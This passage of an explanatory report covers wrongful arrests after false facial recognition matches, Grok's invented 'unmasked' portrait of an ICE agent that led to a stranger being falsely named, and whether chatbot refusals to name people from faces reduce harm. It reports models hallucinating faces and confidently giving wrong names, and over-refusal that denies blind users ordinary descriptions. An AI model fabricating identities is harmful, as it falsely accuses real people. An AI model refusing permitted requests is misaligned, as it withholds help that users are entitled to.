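Buyers can still choose a system whose false alarm rates differ less between groups. In NIST's one-to-many tests, one algorithm gave false alarms about 200 times as often for East Asian women as for European women, while another kept every group within three times the European women's rate. These ratios depend partly on how many people from each group are in the test database, so a police department would have to repeat the comparison on its own database.

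### Robert Williams and the Detroit rules

In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Williams outside his home, in front of his wife and two young daughters, for a shop theft he did not commit. They held him for thirty hours. This was the first publicly reported wrongful arrest in the United States to follow a false face match, according to Open Casebook's *Settlement Agreement in Williams v. City of Detroit*.

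Williams sued the detective, the police chief and the city. He alleged that the detective had misled the magistrate by omitting facts from the warrant application, and that Detroit had no face recognition policy and had not trained its officers (ACLU, *Williams v. City of Detroit*). The parties settled in June 2024. The city agreed to pay $300,000 (White, 2024, *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*) but did not admit liability (ACLU, 2024, *Final Order of Dismissal and Settlement Agreement*).

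The settlement's new rules may matter more than the money. Detroit police can no longer arrest someone on a face match alone, or on a match followed directly by a photo lineup, according to Bloomberg Law's *Facial Recognition Use Limited by Detroit Cops Due to Settlement* (2024). They need other reliable evidence against a person before putting that person's photo in a lineup. Examiners must tell detectives, courts and lawyers about anything that made a search less reliable, according to ACLU of Michigan's *Facial Recognition*. MIRS's *Detroit Police Settle Facial Recognition Lawsuit* reports that the settlement also requires training for officers and an audit of past cases.

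The lineup rules address the risk that a witness will seem to confirm a false match. The software lists an innocent person as a candidate because that person resembles the offender. Police then surround the candidate's photograph with pictures of people who resemble the candidate, and who usually look less like the offender. A witness who picks the closest face will pick the candidate, but this adds little evidence because the choice mostly reflects the same resemblance that produced the match.

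Suppose witnesses pick the real offender 80% of the time and a close lookalike 60% of the time. A positive identification then raises the chance that a candidate is the offender only from 1 in 22 to about 1 in 17. Checking where the candidate was that day is much more informative. If every offender was in the right city, but only 1 in 100 false candidates was, passing this check alone raises the chance from 1 in 22 to about 83%.

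Detectives' own eyes don't add much either. Dillon's complaint says professional face examiners made errors about 30% of the time in simulated tasks.

### Fifteen known arrests, and probably more

The number of known cases has grown quickly. The Washington Post had counted at least eight wrongful arrests by January 2025, according to the OECD's *AI Facial Recognition Error Leads to Wrongful Arrests in the US* (2025). In April 2026 Yu and Wessler, of the ACLU, listed fourteen. Dillon's complaint, filed that July, raised the count to fifteen by adding Jalil Richardson of Charlotte, North Carolina. Florida authorities had extradited him to Jacksonville over a car theft and held him for nearly three months before prosecutors dropped the charges.

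Several of these people lived far from the crime:

- Kimberlee Williams, an Oklahoma grandmother who is not reported to be related to Robert Williams, spent six months in jail over bank frauds in Maryland, a state she had never visited.
- Angela Lipps, from Tennessee, spent nearly six months in jail after police in Fargo, North Dakota, wrongly linked her to bank fraud there. She lost her home.
- Dillon lives more than 300 miles from the McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach where a man tried to lure a child. Police arrested him for it, though he says he had never been to the city, and prosecutors later dropped the charges.

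Dillon alleges that witnesses described the suspect as a regular customer, and that the officer left this and other facts in Dillon's favor out of his warrant application. Police reply that they had more than a face match, because two witnesses picked Dillon from a group of photographs. Biometric Update reported that the Jacksonville sheriff, T.K. Waters, said he would throw out an officer who offered him a match as probable cause. But if Dillon's account is right, the witnesses may have picked him because he looks like the suspect.

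Kimberlee Williams's case shows how a tentative match can come to seem certain as people pass it on. A bank investigator sent the suspect's picture to an email list for police and private investigators, and someone on the list ran a search and sent back her name. The investigator told police in one county that the identification came from facial recognition software. Police in two other counties heard only that somebody had "recognized" her as a suspect in the earlier investigation, so nothing in the message would have given a detective reason to be suspicious.

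New York police made 2,878 arrests with the help of face recognition in its first five years. Fifteen is small by comparison, but it can't serve as an error rate because police often don't have to disclose a search and cases can take years to surface. Police arrested Kimberlee Williams in June 2021, for example, and the public learned of it in April 2026. New York's police department has disputed that it made any false arrests from face matches, Biometric Update reported in 2025.

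Most of the people on the list are Black, which fits the test results on false matches. But the makeup of mugshot databases and officers' choices about whom to search for could also contribute, so we can't tell from the list how much of the pattern comes from the software.

### The invented face in Minneapolis

On January 7, 2026, a US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) agent shot and killed Renee Good, 37, in Minneapolis. The agent wore a mask in the eyewitness videos. Within hours, X users were asking Grok to "unmask" him, and the resulting portraits spread as if they were photographs, according to NPR's *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent* (2026). In *Photos Of Unmasked ICE Agent Involved In Renee Nicole Good Shooting*, Duke (2026) found that no recording showed him without the mask before or after the shooting.

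An image generator can't recover a nose and mouth that the camera didn't record. It draws features that would look natural below the visible eyes and forehead, though many others would fit equally well. An expert told NPR that AI enhancement tends to hallucinate facial details. The sharp result is misleading because viewers can't tell which parts were recorded and which were generated.

Posts on X and Facebook then falsely named the agent as Steve or Steven Grove. A man of that name owns a gun shop in Springfield, Missouri, and resembles the face Grok drew. He does not work for ICE, and he told PolitiFact that he had never been to Minnesota. Gizmodo reported that messages flooded his Facebook account. Another Steve Grove, also uninvolved, is chief executive of the Minnesota Star Tribune in Minneapolis, and Gizmodo suggested that the rumor may have started with his name. A federal court filing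 that matched official descriptions of the agent gave the name Jonathan Ross.

If the name came first, the gun shop owner's resemblance to the portrait was a coincidence that made the rumor more convincing. A face search on the portrait could have done the same damage to other people. The face belongs to nobody, so the search would have returned lookalikes. In the formula above, h would be close to zero and nearly every candidate would be a false match.

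### Who has had to answer for it

Most of the arrest cases are civil rights suits against police officers and cities, not defamation suits. The plaintiff must show that police lacked probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to believe that this person committed the crime. An individual officer can also claim qualified immunity, which protects officials unless they violated a clearly established right.

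That defense failed at an early stage in Kentucky on November 6, 2026. Alain Vizcay Osorio had sued Ryan Kilmer, a Florence detective, after being arrested for check fraud. Prosecutors had dropped the charges after Osorio showed he had not been at the bank. Judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss the suit, writing that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). Kilmer denies wrongdoing and can still contest the facts. Osorio is not among the ACLU's fifteen.

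Jason Killinger sued over an arrest in Reno, Nevada, that followed a match by a casino's system. According to Biometric Update, his amended complaint says the officer testified in January 2026 that the arrest "never should have happened" and that the match had needed corroboration. The ACLU and the Innocence Project have since taken up his case, according to *Civil liberties groups join lawsuit over Reno PD* (Burt, 2026). Lipps is seeking $10 million from Fargo and a detective, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026).

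No court appears to have held a face recognition vendor liable for any of the known wrongful arrests, and Dillon did not sue one. Vendors can point out that they supplied a list of possible matches and that police decided to make the arrest. Clearview AI, a large vendor, includes a disclaimer in its search results saying they are not reliable identifications, according to the ACLU of Ohio. This disclaimer is a better defense than a chatbot's general notice because it concerns the specific result the officer is looking at.

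But the warnings haven't worked well. The ACLU of Maryland wrote that in most of the known cases, police had received a warning and arrested an innocent person anyway. A plaintiff could therefore argue that a reasonable vendor would design the software to reject pictures too poor in quality to search. That plaintiff would at least be identifying a specific precaution, which Walters never did in his suit against OpenAI.

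Businesses that run their own searches are more exposed to legal action. From 2012 to 2020, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to look for shoplifters, and its staff confronted innocent customers and searched an 11-year-old girl because of false matches. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, banned the company from using the technology in its stores for five years. No customer had to prove defamation for the commission to impose the ban, but the ban did not clear the people who had been falsely accused.

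Neither Steve Grove appears to have sued over the Minneapolis posts. The clearest defendant would be whoever first attached the name to the face, since that person stated as fact that an identifiable man had killed someone. The gun shop owner would probably count as a private person and have to prove only negligence, and naming a stranger from an AI-generated portrait looks careless. The newspaper executive might have to prove actual malice.

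Section 230 would very probably protect X for hosting the posts. It would help xAI less with the portraits, because nobody else provided the invented features. But a portrait with no name on it is an accusation against a real man only if readers recognize him in it, as they recognized the real Artemus Jones in a comic sketch. The gun shop owner would have to show that people recognized him from the face itself, rather than looking him up after reading his name in someone's post.

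## Does refusing to name people from their faces reduce the harm?

An assistant that never names a stranger from a photograph can't give the wrong name. Some developers have therefore trained their chatbots not to identify a person in an image when the only evidence is the face. These chatbots will still describe the person's clothes, expression and surroundings, and they may use a name that appears in a caption or on a name tag or jersey, or one that the user supplies.

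This rule is stricter than abstention, because an assistant that follows it declines to name even Barack Obama, whose face it has almost certainly learned.

### Who follows the rule

OpenAI tightened its rule on naming people from their faces in 2023, while testing a version of GPT-4 that accepts images. At one point it limited the model to naming public figures, according to ID Tech Wire's *OpenAI Restricts GPT-4's Facial Recognition Capabilities*. The public version refused to name even famous people or confirm whether two pictures showed the same person, according to Understanding AI's *We need to talk about facial recognition*.

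OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) reports that the model refused more than 98% of requests to identify people in test photographs, and that OpenAI reduced the model's accuracy at naming them to 0%. The photographs showed celebrities, members of Congress, and OpenAI employees, who represented semi-private and private people. Biometric Update reported that the company was concerned about privacy, but also that the model might invent a person's name. But *An Early Evaluation of GPT-4V(ision)* (2023), an outside study, noted "inconsistent refusal behavior" on questions about identity, race and age.

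Anthropic's current rule is equally broad. According to *Vision*, Anthropic's developer guide, which covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2, Claude "cannot be used to name people in images and refuses to do so". Read literally, the rule makes no exception for a legible name tag.

The clearest evidence about Google and Meta is how their models behave. In July 2025, blogger Max Woolf (minimaxir, 2025) asked six models to name any notable people in four images. One showed Woolf, who is not a public figure. Another was a poster for a new Fantastic Four film, released after some of the models had finished training.

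| Model | Barack Obama | Max Woolf | Priscilla Chan and Mark Zuckerberg | Four actors on the poster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | Declined | Declined | Declined | Declined |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | Gave no name | Gave no name | Gave no names | Gave no names |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | Correct | Nobody notable | Correct | Correct |
| Llama 4 Scout (Meta) | Correct | Nobody notable | Right names, wrong order | Four wrong names |
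| Mistral Small 3.2 | Correct | Declined | Named Sheryl Sandberg instead of Chan | Five wrong names |
| Qwen 2.5-VL (Alibaba) | Correct | Nobody notable | Correct | Named the characters |

Four images are too few to estimate an error rate, but they show a clear difference between companies. Mistral's model named Obama, then told Woolf that it couldn't identify people in images. Grok's misidentification of Ahmed al Ahmed after the Bondi Beach shooting suggests that xAI was not enforcing a rule like OpenAI's.

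OpenAI's newer models still name some people in photographs. In *Mandela-Bench*, Bao, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 36 models whether edited versions of famous images were authentic. In one set of photographs, the researchers had replaced a public figure's face with a synthetic one. GPT-5.6 gave that person's name unprompted in 23.5% of its answers, compared with 74.2% for Google's Gemini-3.8-Flash, and the name must have come from the rest of the scene. OpenAI could still be restricting identification by face while its model infers some names from famous settings.

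### How developers produce a refusal

Developers can put the rule against naming people from their faces in the model's training, in the instructions it gets before each conversation, or in a separate program that checks its answers. OpenAI gave GPT-4V extra safety training and added safeguards outside the model. In this kind of training, people compare answers and the model learns to produce the ones they prefer, which can teach it to refuse a whole class of requests.

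In 2024 Anthropic also used an instruction, which Willison (2024) quotes as telling Claude to respond "as if it is completely face blind". If a user named the person in a picture, Claude was allowed to discuss that person but not to confirm that the name matched the face. Willison wondered whether Claude would be more willing to work with faces when developers used it without this instruction. A year later, minimaxir found nothing specifically about privacy in the instructions for Anthropic's website. Claude still declined to name anyone when Woolf used it through an API, so by then the refusal probably came from training.

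An output filter could instead delete any name that appears neither in the user's question nor in the picture's visible text. This would also remove names the model invented, but it would keep a name taken from a misleading caption.

A developer can also remove biometric information from the training data, as *Safe-LLaVA* (2026) did. Its automated cleaning made the right correction in at most 90.4% of cases and had a false-positive rate of 5.6%.

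### What the refusal rates measure

A model that refused every request would have a perfect refusal rate but be useless, so developers also count over-refusals, in which a model declines something the rule allows, such as describing a stranger's coat. OpenAI's *o3 and o4 mini system card* reports separate scores for avoiding forbidden answers and complying with harmless requests in its general safety tests.

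For false accusations, the most important number is the share of requests that end in a wrong name. If a model refuses a share r of requests, and a share a of the names it gives otherwise are right, that share is

(1 − r) × (1 − a)

If a model names the right person in 90% of its answers, refusing 98% of requests reduces wrong names from 10% of requests to 0.2%. We can't tell from OpenAI's 0% accuracy figure how often GPT-4V gave a wrong name, because refusals and wrong names both count as inaccurate. If every answer it gave had named the wrong person, wrong names could have made up almost 2% of requests.

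Most recent refusal studies don't measure whether models name people. *VISTA* (2026) reports how often six models declined questions about pictured people from five demographic groups. Qwen2-VL refused 35% to 51% of the time and Phi-3.5-Vision 49% to 65%, depending on the group, and both refused most often when the person was Asian. Some of these refusals were clearly excessive, such as "I cannot describe this person." The other four models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, refused at most 2.2% of the time. Models can therefore avoid high rates of over-refusal, but the study doesn't show whether those four would also have withheld a name.

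In *FaceXBench* (2025), GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, scored 47% on questions about bias and fairness, while the best model scored about 70%. The paper found that GPT-4o often declined to answer because of its safety training.

*PII-VisBench* (Shahariar, 2026) tested 18 open models and found that they refused more often when the person was less well known. When the models did answer, 9.1% of their answers about the most visible people contained personal information, compared with 5.3% for the least visible. This is reassuring for private people, but the study measured disclosure of personal details in general and doesn't show how often a name was wrong.

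Models vary widely in how accurately they name people from their faces. Woolf roughly estimates, based on further unpublished images, that Gemini named public figures correctly more than 90% of the time. Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *VLMs Need Words* that InternVL3.5, a family of open models, could not recognize most of the celebrities they tested.

Shahgir and colleagues also asked models to match a face to one of four others, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. Qwen3-VL-8B was right about 84% of the time for celebrities it recognized but only 66% for AI-generated strangers. The researchers argue that models rely on names they have learned and compare unfamiliar faces poorly. If so, private people are at higher risk of a wrong match, even though the models' internal representations often contain enough visual detail to match faces more accurately.

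No study appears to report both how often current assistants refuse to name private people and how often the names they do give are wrong.

### Preventing wrong names and protecting privacy

Refusal also suppresses correct names. Suppose users ask an assistant to identify public figures in 1,000 photographs, and without a refusal rule it would name 900 correctly and 100 incorrectly. If the rule makes it refuse 98% of the requests in each group, the rule prevents 98 wrong identifications and 882 correct ones.

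The case for refusing is much stronger with private people. The model has probably never learned their faces, so almost any name it gives without help from a caption will be wrong. Refusing therefore deprives the user of very little useful information and protects people the model would have wrongly named.

Refusal protects the anonymity of the person in a picture only when the model would have named them correctly, because a wrong name doesn't reveal who they are. At present, models can correctly name mostly famous people, whose names are seldom secret, though a politician may still want to visit a clinic unrecognized. The privacy benefit would grow if future models learned to recognize ordinary people.

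A model can also invade someone's privacy without naming them from their face. *MultiPriv* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether more than 50 models could connect scattered photographs, documents and other clues to the right person among 40 fictitious people. It reports that 60% of widely used models could do this kind of reasoning, with accuracy of up to 80%. Safety refusals varied inconsistently across languages and types of information. An assistant that declines to name a woman might therefore still work out that she is the patient in a medical record.

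Refusing to name people from their faces helps only when an assistant would have supplied the wrong name. It would have prevented Grok's mistake about al Ahmed, but not the known wrongful arrests, because those began with dedicated face searches. It would also have allowed Grok's portraits of the masked ICE agent in Minneapolis, so xAI would have needed a separate rule against inventing a hidden face.

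No study measures how much harm refusal has prevented. Researchers could show the same pictures of apparent wrongdoing to assistants that refuse to name people and assistants that don't, but they would also need to know how often users believe and repeat the wrong names. For now, the case for refusal rests on reasoning and a few incidents. The reasoning is strong for private people, because refusing to name them gives up few correct answers.

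### When the scene supplies the name

The rule's greatest weakness is that it covers only faces. Llama and Mistral got the poster wrong because they recognized a Fantastic Four film and named actors from earlier ones. Mistral probably made a similar mistake when it identified Chan as Sandberg. minimaxir points out that Sandberg looks nothing like Chan but appears in many photographs with Zuckerberg.

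Bao and colleagues tested this weakness with 132 famous photographs in which a synthetic face replaced the public figure's. When asked who was in the picture, six of the 36 models named the original public figure at least half the time, and the worst did so in 72.7% of its answers.

An inability to tell the faces apart doesn't fully explain these errors. One model, Kimi-K3, could tell the new face from the original in 55 of 119 cases when it saw only the faces. When it saw those 55 edited photographs whole, it still judged 63.6% of them authentic. This shows that a familiar setting can outweigh a face that doesn't fit. Error rates may be quite different for ordinary photographs, such as a snapshot of a street fight, because there is no famous original for a model to recognize.

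An assistant that never names people from their faces can still make a false accusation. It could use the lettering on Brian Lee's van to identify the thief beside it as Lee, or identify a football fan in a brawl as the player whose name is on the fan's shirt. Web pages can also mislead, as when MSN's use of Dave Fanning's photograph falsely suggested that he was on trial.

The assistant should therefore report the clue without treating it as proof. It can tell the user that Lee's name is on the van but that nothing in the picture establishes who the man is.

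A further rule could forbid the assistant from using an image to link the person in it to a crime, even if the user supplies the name. OpenAI applied a similar rule in 2023 when it trained GPT-4V to refuse "ungrounded inferences", meaning conclusions that the picture and the user's text don't support, such as which of several people is most dangerous. The proposed rule should also cover requests to compare a named neighbor with a picture of a robber, because the user already has a suspect and may treat a vague resemblance as confirmation.

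This would address cases like Lee's, which the face rule doesn't cover. Ordinary users would lose little, since they could still get a description of a family photograph or the text of a caption. If a news agency's caption reports an arrest, the assistant could repeat that with attribution, as long as it didn't present the arrest as proof of guilt.

### What refusal costs, and where people go instead

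Blind people lose the most when AI systems refuse to name people from their faces. OpenAI developed GPT-4V's image descriptions partly with Be My Eyes, which makes tools for people with low vision. By September 2023, 16,000 blind and low-vision testers were requesting an average of 25,000 descriptions a day. According to OpenAI, testers repeatedly asked what people's faces looked like, which sighted people learn just by being in public.

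Early restrictions went beyond withholding names. The app stopped describing people and blurred their faces, The Decoder reported. This disappointed Jonathan Mosen, a blind podcaster in New Zealand who had called the tool "extraordinary", according to ID Tech Wire. OpenAI then set out to let the app describe faces without naming anyone, and said it hoped to eventually find a way for blind people to identify others as sighted people do.

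Blind users also have a particular reason to want few wrong names, because they can't check a name against the face. One tester told Be My Eyes that the app had "very confidently" reported a menu item that didn't exist. A confident wrong name could lead them to trust a stranger or accuse a friend.

Journalists and investigators lose a quick lead when an assistant won't name a person at a protest or in a war, but they probably don't lose much reliable evidence. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave seven chatbots ten news photographs and asked for the location, date and source of each. The chatbots often got these wrong, according to Columbia Journalism Review, and a reporter has even less reason to trust an unsupported guess about who is in the picture.

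Refusal can also block legitimate research, such as finding election candidates in thousands of Instagram posts. But researchers can use open-source face recognition programs instead. *Seeing Candidates at Scale* (2026) notes that these can run on a researcher's own computer, which avoids sending the pictures to another company.

A user whom ChatGPT refuses can upload the same picture to PimEyes, a public face search service. The Decoder pointed out in 2023 that PimEyes and Clearview AI could identify far more people than GPT-4, which recognized only those with many pictures online. In 2024 two Harvard students connected Meta's camera glasses to PimEyes and a language model to look up strangers they passed, so users don't have to upload each picture themselves.

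If a chatbot refuses to name someone and the user turns to a face search service, a false accusation can become more convincing, because the user gets a real photograph of a lookalike, often with a link to the lookalike's name. Nobody appears to have measured how many people do this. Many casual users presumably give up, so refusal probably still prevents some errors, but it does little to stop someone determined to identify a stranger.

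### Alternatives to refusing everyone

The simplest alternative is to name only public figures, as OpenAI briefly did. But a model has to identify someone before it can determine whether that person is a public figure. If a private man at a riot resembles an actor, the model may name him as the actor under this rule and falsely place the actor at the riot. If the actor sued in an American court, he would probably have to prove actual malice.

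An exception for famous people would also work better for some groups than others. Shahgir and colleagues used East Asian men in their face experiment because the models recognized celebrities from that group more consistently than celebrities from other groups, such as African men. A developer would have to test the exception separately for different groups and decide how famous someone must be to qualify.

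An opt-in gallery is more promising for blind users. The user's relatives and friends would agree to provide labeled photographs, and the software would compare a new face only with those. A small gallery greatly reduces chance matches. If the software wrongly matches two different people once in 10,000 comparisons, checking a stranger's face against 50 contacts would produce a false match about once in 200 searches, while checking it against 10 million faces would produce about 1,000 false matches each time.

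Current refusals can get in the way of recognizing people who have consented to it. *MMPB* (2025) describes models that answer "Unknown" when a user asks whether a person is in a picture, even after seeing a labeled photograph of that person. A developer would need to make an exception for consenting contacts and should probably use dedicated face-matching software, since general models compare unfamiliar faces poorly. *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Recognition* (2025) warns that general models' scores on tests like FaceXBench aren't comparable with the published accuracy of dedicated software. A developer would need to run both on the same test before choosing between them.

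Confidence thresholds could make either alternative safer. The system would give a name only if its confidence score exceeded a limit the developer had tested on similar photographs. But a chatbot's own statement that it is 95% sure is a poor substitute for a tested score. A threshold may also fail when a familiar setting raises the model's confidence in the wrong name.

Having a person check the AI's identification helps if that person has other evidence. Be My Eyes lets a user leave the AI session and speak to a sighted volunteer, who could read a name tag the AI missed. A volunteer who only compares the same two faces adds much less, for the same reason that Detroit no longer lets police go straight from a face match to a photo lineup. At a family gathering, a blind user can check the name by asking the person. Someone with a photograph of a robbery usually can't do that, so they should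 find out where the named person was that day before repeating the name.
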